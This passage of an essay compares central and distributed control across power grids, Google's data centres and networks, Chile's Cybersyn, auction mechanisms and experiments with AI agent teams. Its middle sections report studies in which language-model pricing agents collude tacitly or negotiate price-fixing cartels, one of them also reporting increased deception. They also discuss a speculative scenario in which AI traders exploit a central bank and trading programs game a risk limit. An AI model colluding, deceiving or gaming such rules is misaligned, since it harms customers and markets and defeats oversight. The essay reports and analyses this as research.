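Economic dispatch sits above both layers and finds the cheapest way to meet demand. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, runs it every five minutes. According to ESIG's *ERCOT Regulation Service*, demand and generation both vary within those five minutes, so the faster layers have to correct imbalances between runs. In December 2025, ERCOT switched to a system that also decides how much capacity to hold in reserve (ERCOT, 2025). Previously, most reserve assignments were fixed the day before. Now, according to ESIG's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B)* (2026), each run compares a megawatt's value as energy with its value as reserve. The central layer therefore determines how much reserve capacity the local layers can use.

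| Layer | Typical timescale | Measures | Sends | Can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Seconds | Frequency at the generator | More or less power | The generator's dispatch target, briefly |
| Automatic generation control | Minutes | Area frequency and exchanges with neighbours | Signals to raise or lower output | Dispatch targets, until the next run |
| Economic dispatch | Five minutes | Offers, demand and the limits of lines and generators | Target outputs and prices | Earlier targets, but not a generator's reported limits |
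| Standards | Years | Past performance | Governor settings | The rules for the layers below |

Governors have a good deal of freedom (top row), but within limits set by the centre (bottom row). The centre designs and audits the local loop without having to operate it. Texas RE's regional standard, *BAL-001-TRE-3*, prescribes how strongly a governor must respond and how small a deviation it may ignore. After a disturbance, inspectors compare each generator's actual response with the expected one, starting with the period from 20 to 52 seconds after the event.

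If the control room fails, governors keep working because they need no outside signal. Relays can still disconnect chosen users, such as a smelter that has agreed to this, within a fraction of a second of frequency falling too far. But frequency no longer returns to 60 hertz, and the search for a cheaper mix of generators stops. In an area that responds with 500 megawatts per 0.1 hertz, an evening rise of 500 megawatts in demand would leave frequency at 59.9 hertz until somebody intervened. The grid can tolerate this for a while, but each such rise uses up spare capacity. WECC's *EOP-008-2*, a standard for the loss of a control centre, so gives operators at most two hours to bring full backup into service.

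### Google's data centres

Google's Borg system decides which of the company's computers run which programs. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, explain that it divides the machines into cells. The median cell has about 10,000 machines. Each cell has one central controller, the Borgmaster, and every machine runs a small agent, the Borglet, which starts tasks, restarts them if they fail and manages the machine's resources. Every few seconds, the Borgmaster collects each machine's state and sends it any new instructions. The Borgmaster can stop a low-priority task to make room for a higher-priority one. A slower process outside Borg sets quotas, typically for months at a time, based on how much hardware Google expects to have.

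Many users request more memory and processor time than their programs will use, for the same reason that Soviet managers hoarded steel. The Borgmaster doesn't have to rely on these requests, because Borglets measure actual use. It temporarily assigns the unused portion to low-priority work that can tolerate interruption.

Five copies of the Borgmaster run at once, and if the active one fails, another usually takes over in about ten seconds. If all five fail, programs already running continue. But users cannot start new jobs or change existing ones, and nothing moves work off machines that break, so the cell slowly loses capacity.

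It is harder to handle cases where the Borgmaster loses contact with machines. When a machine stops responding, the Borgmaster eventually restarts its tasks elsewhere, and if the machine reappears, the Borgmaster tells it to stop the duplicates. But if thousands of machines stop responding together, the Borgmaster cannot tell whether the machines or the network connecting them has failed. Borg therefore limits how fast it moves tasks from unreachable machines, since the tasks may still be running.

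Verma and colleagues had not found a limit to how many machines one Borgmaster could manage. Google kept cells separate mainly so that an operator's mistake in one could not spread to others. But splitting a cell into smaller ones would require significantly more machines to do the same work.

AI has since improved the central part of Borg without taking it over. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that an AI system of the same name devised a scheduling rule that had been in production for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The rule is simple code that engineers can read and debug. The AI had time to search for it during design, and the code makes the fast scheduling decisions without the AI.

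### Google's network

B4, the private network that connects Google's data centres, is more centralised. *B4 and After*, by Hong, Mandal and colleagues, describes it as larger than the company's connection to the public internet. *Hybrid SDN Evolution* (2021) describes a central server that chooses paths across the whole network and a controller at each site that manages local traffic. Below these, routers forward data along the paths they have received. Choosing paths centrally makes better use of the links, because a router that reserves capacity for itself may take a path that suits its own traffic but blocks a better arrangement overall. Under central control, Google has run links at close to full capacity.

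In *A Decentralized SDN Architecture for the WAN*, Krentsel, Saran and colleagues (2024) explain that routers "fail static" when they lose contact with their controllers, meaning they keep using the last paths they received. This works until conditions change. In one incident, a misconfiguration cut off part of the control network while engineers were bringing cables back into service. The routers could not learn about the restored cables, and severe congestion lasted until engineers found and fixed the fault. As a further backup, the routers run older protocols that find a short path to each destination without the controllers. Those protocols ignore how much traffic a path can carry, so they preserve connections but may overload them.

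Of the B4 network's 41 largest outages over four years, 52 per cent had a cause related to its elaborate control system. Krentsel and colleagues therefore propose moving the controller into the routers. Each router would broadcast the state of its own links and its traffic, assemble a picture of the whole network from the others' broadcasts, and run the same path-finding program the central server runs today. It would then write the complete path into each piece of data it sent, so the routers along the way would not need to agree on the route.

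This design is hard to classify as central or distributed, because every router has all the information and does the whole calculation but controls only the traffic that starts there. It works because the routers share an owner and an objective, and because the calculation takes less than half of a router's processing capacity, so every site can repeat it. *Decentralizing Software Defined Networking* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on laboratory routers and in simulations that replayed real failures, the design adapted to failures 120 to 150 times faster than the central system. The simpler design was meant to reduce large outages, but Google would need years of operation to find out whether it does.

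### Variety, and Chile's attempt to manage it

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms, gives a general reason for a central controller to leave some responses to others. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, called it the law of requisite variety in 1956. In the simplest case, each disturbance leads to a different outcome under any given response. A controller that faces *D* disturbances with *R* possible responses then cannot reduce the number of outcomes below *D*/*R*. With twelve disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes remain.

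Ten factories that can each be in one of three conditions have 59,049 possible combined states. A ministry with a hundred standard instructions for all ten could not reduce the number of different outcomes below 591. If each factory had its own controller with three responses, the ten controllers together would have 59,049 combinations of responses, enough in principle to hold the outcome constant.

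The law concerns the number of possible responses, regardless of where they come from, though it is often cited as an argument for local control. An AI that sent each factory its own instruction would have as many combinations available as the ten local controllers. It would also need to find out which of the 59,049 states it was facing in time to respond. Delay is a stronger objection than the number of responses to a central controller with good sensors and plenty of computing power.

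In a 1972 book, the British management consultant Stafford Beer set out the viable system model, which incorporates Ashby's law. In this model, any lasting organisation has five functions. Operating units do the work (System 1). Shared schedules and conventions keep them from disrupting one another (System 2). Managers divide resources among the units and audit the results (System 3), while others study the outside world and plan ahead (System 4). System 5 sets overall policy and settles conflicts between present operations and future plans. Every operating unit has the same five functions inside it, so a factory run by a ministry has all five, and so does each workshop in the factory. Beer held that higher levels should restrict a unit's freedom only as much as is needed to hold the whole together.

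The grid fits this model fairly well. Generators with their governors are the operating units, the agreed formula for each area's error is a convention that keeps them from working against each other, and dispatch divides resources. But the model has no equations and does not specify how much freedom a given unit should have, so it is closer to a checklist than to a testable theory.

Beer had a chance to apply it in 1971, when Chile's socialist government, which was rapidly nationalising companies, asked for his help. The resulting project, Cybersyn, linked factories by telex to a mainframe computer in Santiago. Each day the factories sent a few figures on such things as output, raw materials and absenteeism, and statistical software checked them for unusual changes. A warning went first to the factory concerned. The next level up was to be told only if the factory failed to solve the problem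 within an agreed time. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, therefore considers Cybersyn important as a feedback architecture, with selective escalation and human decisions, and not as proof that a computer could optimise a national economy.

Cybersyn did less in practice than its designers planned. Its simulator of the economy remained experimental, and its operations room was never used regularly. The historian Eden Medina records that by May 1973 the project included, to some degree, a little over a quarter of the nationalised companies. Its greatest success came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to weaken the government. Officials relied on telex messages, much more than on the statistics, to find out which goods were short and which roads were open, and to direct the roughly 200 trucks they still had.

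Medina also describes a cement company whose manager noticed that coal was running low and went to the mine to resolve the problem. Cybersyn sent a warning several days later. The statistics were correct, but data moved through the system so slowly that the local loop had already corrected the shortage. A military coup ended the project in September 1973, before anyone could learn whether faster reporting would have made the warnings useful.

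### Different information, one goal

Coordinating layers of control can be surprisingly hard even when they share an objective. In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed this with a problem that has only two controllers, one decision each and simple equations.

Suppose a controller at a factory reads a power imbalance exactly, but changing it is expensive. A central controller can then remove any imbalance for free, but its meter has random errors. The imbalance typically has a size of 5 and the meter error a size of 1 (in both cases the standard deviation of a bell curve centred on zero). If *x* is the original imbalance, *u* the factory's correction and *r* the imbalance that remains at the end, both controllers want to minimise the average of

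0.04*u*² + *r*².

If the factory removes the whole imbalance, the average cost is 0.04 × 25, or 1. If the factory does nothing, the centre must rely on its meter, and the cost is about 0.96. When each controller responds in proportion to its reading, no pair of rules does noticeably better. Proportional rules are best for a single controller with equations like these, and engineers had expected the same for two.

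Witsenhausen found a better strategy, in which the factory pushes every positive imbalance to exactly +5 and every negative one to exactly −5. When the central meter reads 4.2, the centre can be almost certain that the true figure is 5, and removes all of it. The factory's action changes the imbalance and also lets the centre infer its value, which lowers the average cost to about 0.40. Later researchers reduced the cost to about 0.167 by using more than two levels. Nobody has a fast general method for the class of problems that includes a closely related version of this one with whole-number values.

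The difficulty arises only because the factory can't send its exact reading to the centre. If it could, the factory would do nothing, the centre would remove the whole imbalance and the cost would be zero. This is a good reason to build explicit channels between layers, and to agree on conventions like the grid's error formula where a channel would be too slow. It also qualifies the idea that a shared objective function would be enough for AI subsystems to coordinate smoothly. They might find clever strategies like Witsenhausen's, but an inspector who watched the factory push a small imbalance up to 5 would have trouble seeing why.

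### How the layers fail

Well-designed controllers can become unstable when they act together. Suppose two of them read the same shortage without delay and each corrects 120 per cent of it. Either alone would overshoot a little and settle. Together they correct 240 per cent, so a shortage of 100 megawatts becomes a surplus of 140, then a shortage of 196. NERC warns of a similar effect among very fast power sources, which can "bounce" in opposite directions. Engineers usually prevent this by assigning each controller a fixed share of the correction, or by making each layer several times slower than the one below it, so that the lower layer settles before the upper one responds. A central AI that sped up its decisions to match the local loops could lose this second protection.

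A local loop can also conceal a problem until the loop runs out of capacity. If a generator with 100 megawatts to spare covers a fault that worsens by 10 megawatts an hour, frequency looks normal for ten hours and then drops. A centre that monitors only frequency gets no warning, so it also needs to monitor how much the local loop is compensating and how much capacity it has left. ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025) describes how generators in Texas report their upper and lower limits every few seconds and how dispatch keeps its instructions within them.

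Spain's grid operators lacked some of this visibility before the blackout of 28 April 2025. The problem was high voltage, which generators can limit by absorbing reactive power. pv magazine reports that operators could not see in real time how far generators' reactive power fell short of what the grid needed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, found that many wind and solar plants had no local feedback loop for voltage. They absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so when their output fell quickly, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

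Central control was too slow to make up for this. Operators had damped an earlier oscillation, but doing so raised the voltage. They switched the voltage-lowering equipment by hand, and about 42 per cent of its capacity was still disconnected a minute before the collapse. The first large group of generators shut down at 12:32:57, and by 12:33:21 Spain had lost its connections to France and Morocco. The automatic defences worked as designed, disconnecting users as frequency fell, but their designers had not planned for excess voltage.

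Conventional power stations had targets for reactive power, which they were supposed to follow at least 75 per cent of the time. Some did not, and the rules did not say how quickly they had to respond to a change. If a plant cannot reach its target, or cannot reach it fast enough, the central plan is wrong even though no one has changed it. Better measurement would have revealed the shortfall, but a plant that could have met its target had little reason to try harder, because missing it had no economic consequence.

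## Subsystems with goals of their own

Unlike a generator's governor, the company that owns the generator might gain by holding back power when frequency falls. When subsystems have different goals from the centre and information it lacks, the centre has to consider what each of them gains by telling the truth and following instructions. That depends on whether the subsystem is run by people, by an AI that works for someone else, or by a copy of the controller.

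### Who the subsystem works for

Putting an AI in charge of human managers makes inspection easier but leaves most of the old incentive problems in place. The centre does, however, understand what motivates these managers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) points out that a human trader who breaches a limit risks dismissal or prosecution.

An AI agent that runs the smelter for its owner has no career to lose, so it may serve the owner more faithfully than a human manager would, but it still has the owner's reasons to mislead the controller. Brunnermeier adds that such agents create a new problem because they pursue the objective as written. Suppose a trading program must maximise returns while keeping value-at-risk, a standard measure of likely losses, below a limit. The measure ignores the size of the rarest losses, so the program may find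 positions that look safe but occasionally lose enormous sums. The program's explanation of its decision is weak evidence, because it need not match the computation that produced the decision.

A copy of the controller with the same objective function has no reason to mislead it. Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, designs payments for networks of AI agents, but acknowledges that the payments add nothing when all costs are public and the centre can assign actions. The system is then just distributed computation. The only difficulty left for copies is the one in Witsenhausen's problem, where two controllers with the same goal could not exchange their readings.

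Few agents are copies in this sense. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that to be copies, two agents built on language models would need the same underlying model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same instructions. If the smelter and the foundry both rent the controller's model and each tells it to cut its own electricity bill, their two agents will think alike but compete with each other.

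### Paying for the loss to others

A common price worked well for the two workshops that shared 6 units of power, but it gives a large user a reason to lie. At the correct price of 4, the first workshop uses 4 units to make goods worth 32, pays 16 and keeps 16. Suppose it understates the value of each unit by 2. Demand then appears to match supply at a price of 3, and the workshop gets 3.5 units. It makes goods worth 29.75, pays 10.50 and keeps 19.25. Total output falls from 44 to 43.5.

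The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, named after three economists, removes this temptation. Each unit reports what every possible allocation would be worth to it, and the centre chooses the allocation with the highest total. Each unit then pays the loss that its presence causes to the others. If *v*ₘ is the value that unit *m* reports and *x*\* is the chosen allocation, unit *n* pays

*p*ₙ = αₙ − Σₘ≠ₙ *v*ₘ(*x*\*),

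where αₙ is the highest total value the others could have had without *n*.

If the first workshop were absent, the second would use 4 units to make goods worth 16. With both present, the second gets 2 units and makes goods worth 12. The first workshop therefore pays the difference of 4 and keeps 28. If it understated its needs as before, it would pay 2.25 and keep 27.50. Lying would leave it 0.5 worse off, the same amount by which total output would fall.

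Ausubel and Milgrom prove in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that this holds in general. A unit's gain is its own true value, plus the value the others report, minus αₙ. Because αₙ depends only on the others' reports, the unit cannot affect it, and so it gains most when the centre maximises the sum of the first two terms. The centre does that if the unit tells the truth. Truth is therefore the best report whatever the others say, and no unit has to spend money finding out about its rivals. The payments must be real, however, because an imaginary charge is enough for programs that share a goal but would not deter a smelter's agent from misreporting.

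Agents do not always find the strategy that serves them best. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested language models in a sealed-bid VCG auction, where no bidder can do better than bidding truthfully, and found that whether they bid truthfully depended on the model.

### When losing bidders collude

The proof covers lies by a single unit acting alone. Suppose a controller has two blocks of computing time to sell. Unit A has a job worth 10 that needs both blocks. Units B and C each want one block and value it at 3. If all three report truthfully, A gets both blocks and pays 6, the total value B and C would have gotten from them.

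If B and C each report 8, their total of 16 beats A's 10, and each wins a block. Without B, the best use of the blocks would have been A's job, worth 10. With B present, the others get a reported value of only 8, all of it C's. B therefore pays 10 − 8 = 2, and so does C. Each makes a profit of 1. The true value of the allocation falls from 10 to 6, and the controller collects 4 instead of 6. If B and C had each reported 10, they would have paid nothing.

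Each lie lowers only the other bidder's payment. The scheme therefore requires trust, because if B reported 8 while C told the truth, B would win but pay 7 for a block worth 3. But if C does report 8, B cannot gain by returning to the truth, since it would still win and still pay 2. Unlike members of an ordinary cartel, the bidders therefore can't profit by cheating on each other.

Ausubel and Milgrom describe a similar case with two radio licences and show that one bidder could do the same under two names. A firm that wanted both blocks at 3 each could register as B and C. Software agents can open accounts easily, so a controller that sells to them needs to know who is behind each account.

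The scheme depends on A needing both blocks together. If A valued each block at 5 separately, B and C would each have to pay 5 and would lose 2. Ausubel and Milgrom show that losing bidders cannot profit in this way when every bidder treats the items as substitutes. Winners can still agree to bid low, but *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that in its setting colluders never gain extra items and seriously reduce total value only in large coalitions. VCG is therefore safer for dividing power among users with diminishing returns than for selling sets of machines that are useless separately.

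### Payments that do not balance

The two workshops pay 4 each under VCG, or 8 in total, whereas a common price would have raised 24. The centre only loses revenue when it is the seller, but it has to put money in when units trade with each other. Suppose one unit owns a block of computing time that is worth 4 to it and 10 to another unit. The buyer pays 4, the value the seller gives up, and the seller receives 10, the value the buyer gains. The centre must supply the remaining 6. William Vickrey, who devised the original auction, recognised this drawback in 1961.

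A better payment rule would not solve the problem. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item, when either value could be the higher one. They proved that if participation is voluntary and no outsider contributes money, no set of rules can ensure that the two trade whenever the buyer values the item more. Grassi, whose payments for AI agents belong to the same family as VCG, does not require the budget to balance.

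A central controller can also make participation compulsory and cover the expected deficit with a fixed fee. Some units might then be worse off than if they had stayed out. That hardly matters if one company owns them all, but independent firms would object.

VCG also doesn't account for how a report made for one decision affects later ones. A foundry that truthfully reports slack tonight may get worse terms next winter, just as Soviet managers who got good results were given higher targets.

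### Units that learn how the centre reacts

Subsystems can also study the controller. In a paper written for a 2026 meeting of central bankers, Brunnermeier asks what would happen if AI traders understood a central bank better than the bank understood them. Central banks set a short-term interest rate but already rely on traders to move the long-term rates that affect households and firms. They also read market prices to find out what traders know.

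AI traders could learn to predict a central bank from its speeches, minutes and past decisions. The bank might be unable to express the traders' learned rules in terms its economists could use, so it would learn less from prices. The traders' past behaviour would also be a poor guide, because they would adapt to each change of policy. Brunnermeier compares this to a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which expert commentators took for a mistake and understood only later.

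Traders who can predict how the central bank will act can exploit it. Central banks find it hard to refuse help in a crisis, so traders could deliberately build up positions so fragile that the bank had to cut rates or lend to them. Soviet firms also relied on rescues, but AI traders might be able to create the emergency themselves, and the bank might not realise this until after it had intervened.

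Brunnermeier doubts that the usual safeguards would work. Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price movement, have helped contain crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening. But AI traders could trigger a halt to shut out rivals, or take positions in advance for the reopening. A kill switch for AI trading might make matters worse, since it would interrupt unfinished hedges and remove the programs that supply most of the market's liquidity. Brunnermeier considers the kill switch partly an illusion, though it would be more credible if regulators kept a separate, slower market where humans could go on trading.

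He recommends strict, blunt rules because each refinement gives a better-informed opponent more to exploit. Deliberate vagueness would stop working, since AI could infer the hidden rule from the bank's behaviour. Only genuine randomness within announced limits would remain unpredictable. He admits that blunt rules penalise good and bad risks alike. Such rules are unnecessary where the centre can measure and tax the harm itself, as it might with the smelter's fumes. His advice applies to rules based on a stand-in for what the centre wants, such as the limit on value-at-risk.

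Brunnermeier presents this as an extreme scenario and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. His argument is speculative, and he offers no case in which AI traders have trapped a central bank. An AI controller might also be less outmatched than a committee of economists would be. Brunnermeier suggests that supervisors should always have a more capable model than the firms they supervise, but even a better model would leave a record of decisions for others to study.

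Robson and Tosi go further in *AI and Political Economy*, arguing that a planning AI would have to model other AIs, including how those AIs model one another, and that this is impossible. People in markets face the same regress and still trade. VCG avoids it as long as units act alone, because each unit's best report doesn't depend on what the others are thinking, but the problem returns if units collude.

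### Whether identical models collude more easily

Two sellers who could both keep prices high face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by undercutting the other, but if both undercut, both earn less than if they had kept prices high. If the sellers are identical models, they may be able to avoid this, because whatever one decides, the other will probably decide too.

Kundu and colleagues tested this reasoning by telling nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a single round of the game. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at 80 per cent similarity, but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further. The models' written reasoning was mainly about their own payoffs and seldom about total welfare, so the same reasoning could support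 a cartel.

Cooperation becomes less reliable in larger groups. In the paper's theoretical model, each player believes that any other player would copy its change of strategy with probability *b*. With *n* players, the loss compared with the best common strategy is at most a fraction 1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹ of the range of possible payoffs. If *b* is 0.95, that limit is 5 per cent for two players and 62 per cent for twenty. In the experiments, cooperation was also much harder with more than two players.

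Sellers in a market meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's prices. In the experiment that most later work follows, Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reports that prices soon rose above the competitive level, although the agents could not communicate and nobody had mentioned coordination. The wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that one version included a warning against undermining profitability and another included a reminder that undercutting a competitor can increase sales.

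Lee then tested whether sellers have to run the same model. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods, using the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. The scores below measure profit on a scale from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (the monopoly level).

| Models running the four sellers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 |
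| Four GPT | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 |
| One of each | 0.02 |

Mixed markets had an average collusion score of 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. Which models took part mattered more than how many. Gemini always opened at 3.00, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and even after later cuts it charged more than the others. Claude and DeepSeek sellers then priced slightly below it and earned more. GPT's low score does not indicate competition, because its average price of 2.62 was so high that customers stopped buying.

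Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that other differences between sellers do weaken collusion. Two agents with long horizons, both running DeepSeek-R1, kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. When a large model was paired with a smaller one, it was still 21 per cent. The figure was 36 per cent with three sellers but only 3 per cent with five.

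Other evidence suggests that mixing models is weak protection. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that groups of sellers using different models were not always less prone to collude. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found similar levels of collusion whether or not two competitors used the same model. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but telling the agents not to collude did not. Brunnermeier cites a 2025 study in which simpler learning programs coordinated more than language models did. He also notes that Go players became more varied after they began learning from AI.

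How a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Other agents worked from summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range from which their prices were drawn at random. When these agents faced each other, they moved towards competition.

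Agents that can talk to one another, unlike Lee's sellers, often form cartels openly. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, every model tested used a chat channel to negotiate price floors without being prompted to. Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated businesses, reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. Such deals can be fragile. In a later test described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

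A controller would therefore do better to limit what subsystems can learn about one another than to rely on their using different models. Brunnermeier suggests publishing less detailed data and trading in batches at random times, so that colluders cannot quickly identify and punish a defector. These measures would be less effective against B and C, because neither has a reason to defect from their scheme. B and C only need to agree on their false reports beforehand, so the controller would have to prevent them from communicating or detect that they had done so.

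## Experiments that compare central and distributed control

Historical cases make it hard to isolate the effect of the form of control. The Soviet Union differed from its rivals in much more than who set the quantities, and the retail chains that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig studied had several reasons to grow. With simulated economies and teams of AI agents, researchers can keep the task fixed and change mainly who decides. The results so far conflict, partly because the design of some tests favours one side.

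### A planner against a market in simulation

In June 2026, Fernández Salguero published a benchmark that compares how well a planner and two kinds of market supply the same simulated economies. Each economy, or "world", has 150 sectors, 140 firms and ten regions, with randomly generated demand, capacity and input requirements. The planner receives demand figures with a typical error of about 3 per cent. It calculates how much each sector must produce, using the input–output equation that Gosplan's officials could not solve by hand, and gives priority to essential sectors.

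In the market, each firm belongs to one sector and produces more when it expects a better margin. Over ten rounds, prices rise where demand exceeds supply. An augmented market adjusts prices more smoothly and receives extra supply equal to 22 per cent of demand instead of 10 per cent, which is meant to represent hedging against shortages.

A separate program scores the outcomes on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations of rights. It then computes a weighted average of the scores, where lower is better, for each of many random sets of weights, so that the ranking does not depend on one view of what matters.

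| Worlds | Planner | Market | Augmented market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| 5 held-out worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 further worlds, with larger shocks | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner beat the augmented market in every world and under every set of weights. Fernández Salguero also searched for conditions under which the planner would fall behind, varying ten kinds of disruption such as bad data, corruption and attacks on transport. The gap was narrowest when capacity was scarce, where the planner's loss was 0.237 and the market's was 0.318. But the search took only 18 steps in each type of world, while testing every combination of a high and a low value for the ten disruptions would take 1,024.

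Fernández Salguero does not conclude that planning is better. The held-out worlds come from almost the same formulas as the training worlds, so they only weakly test whether the result generalises. More seriously, the planner and the firms face different economies. The planner uses the production network to calculate how much coal the steelworks will need, whereas firms produce goods without buying any inputs. The firms therefore never run short of inputs, but demand for steel also never leads to orders for coal.

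Many sectors have no firms at all. The program assigns 140 firms to 150 sectors at random, so the expected number of empty sectors is

150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰ ≈ 59.

A representative world had 61 empty sectors (40.7 per cent). No firm can move into an empty sector, however high the price there rises, so the simulation leaves out one of the main ways a real market responds to a shortage.

Missing firms do not account for the whole gap, however. In a simulated fuel crisis, essential sectors fell short of demand by an average of 78 per cent under the market, 67 per cent under the augmented market and 8 per cent under the planner. If 41 per cent of the essential sectors had no firm and received nothing, the rest would still have to fall short by an average of 63 per cent for the market's average to reach 78. The simulated firms must also have been too small or too slow to serve the sectors they were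 in.

The planner had a rule that raised essential supply towards 94 per cent of demand wherever capacity allowed. The markets had no comparable measure, such as strategic reserves or rationing. The fuel crisis is therefore better evidence for having an emergency rule than for having a planner.

The scoring helps the planner too. It fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so no disruption can lead the planner to abuse its power. It also compares a sector's total output with what final users want, ignoring what other sectors use up. In the earlier coal and electricity example, it would have recorded no shortage, although households received 10 units too few. Since the planner aims for total output, which is larger than final demand, it can miss its target by some amount before the scoring records a shortage.

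A further test measured whether units would gain by exaggerating their needs. On average they lost, and audits caught 91 per cent of the exaggerations. But the auditor began with a good estimate of each unit's true need, which Soviet planners lacked. All the units also exaggerated at once, so the test does not show what one unit could gain by exaggerating while the others told the truth.

An ordinary computer solved the equations for 2,600 sectors in under a hundredth of a second. But the benchmark provides little evidence for choosing between planning and markets. It also does not test polycentric planning, in which several partly independent centres have overlapping duties, because the regions make no decisions of their own.

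### One agent or a team

Researchers can compare central and distributed control by giving teams of AI agents tasks that people might want done. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of organising language models. The enlarged 2026 version covers 260 combinations of model, organisation and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

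The experiments compared five arrangements of AI agents. In the first, a single agent did the whole task. In the independent arrangement, three agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without checking them. In the decentralised arrangement, three agents debated until they agreed or ran out of rounds. In the centralised arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator divided the task among three others and checked or combined their work. The hybrid arrangement also let those three message each other directly. All five arrangements had the same tools and the same limit on total steps, but single agents usually finished well below the limit. Single agents took about 7 turns on average, compared with 28 for orchestrated teams.

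The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the six benchmarks, followed by the relative change under three of the team arrangements.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Debate | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web search | 32% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
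| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

A gain of 80.8 per cent means that success rose from 35 to 63 per cent of tasks. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, an orchestrator reduced success from 34 to 28 per cent. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

The tasks at the two extremes differ in how easily they can be divided. A question about a merger divides into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which three agents can investigate at the same time. Crafting a wall in Minecraft requires looking up a recipe, placing the materials and making the item, in that order. An orchestrated team would assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Their messages used up steps that a single agent could have spent on the task.

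Web search is the clearest case in which distributed control did better than an orchestrator. Debating agents could follow different leads and compare what they found. However, the relative gain of 9.2 per cent was small, amounting to only three more successes per hundred tasks.

Kim and colleagues repeated the web-search test on three newer models. With GPT-5.2, debate and orchestration tied at 48 per cent. Debate won 50 to 44 with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and orchestration won 48 to 40 with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The averages are almost equal, and with at most 100 tasks per test, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of team beat the single agent with all three models. The results therefore support using some coordination in web search, but they do not favour distributed over central control.

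### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times under debate and 4.4 times under an orchestrator. They estimated these figures from records of the agents' work. The figures measure how much extra computation came from failures of coordination, not the number of wrong answers. This measure is hard to interpret for independent agents, which do not coordinate at all.

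The difference in actual failures was much smaller. On average, single agents failed 53 per cent of tasks, orchestrated teams 54 per cent and independent teams 63 per cent, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate. Orchestrators did prevent some errors by checking agents' work, particularly when an agent had left out information the task required. But once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification by itself had no clear relationship with success.

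They also fitted a formula to predict how well a given team would do. On data held back from the fitting, it accounted for 37.3% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula that used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of how agents coordinated added very little to the prediction.

The formula was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and it picked the best one in 87 per cent of held-out cases. It did worse on the three newer models, wrongly predicting for each that the hybrid would come first.

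Kim and colleagues consider their most reliable finding to be that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. The financial and software results fit this pattern, but the command-line results do not, since adding an orchestrator lowered performance even though a single agent solved only 34 per cent of those tasks. The statistical support is also weaker than they suggest. After a correction for having only six benchmarks, the result that remains significant is that teams do well on tasks where single agents do well. The shrinking benefit of extra agents is not significant at the usual threshold, because chance alone would produce an effect that strong about one time in ten. If the pattern is real, better models will make teams unnecessary for more tasks.

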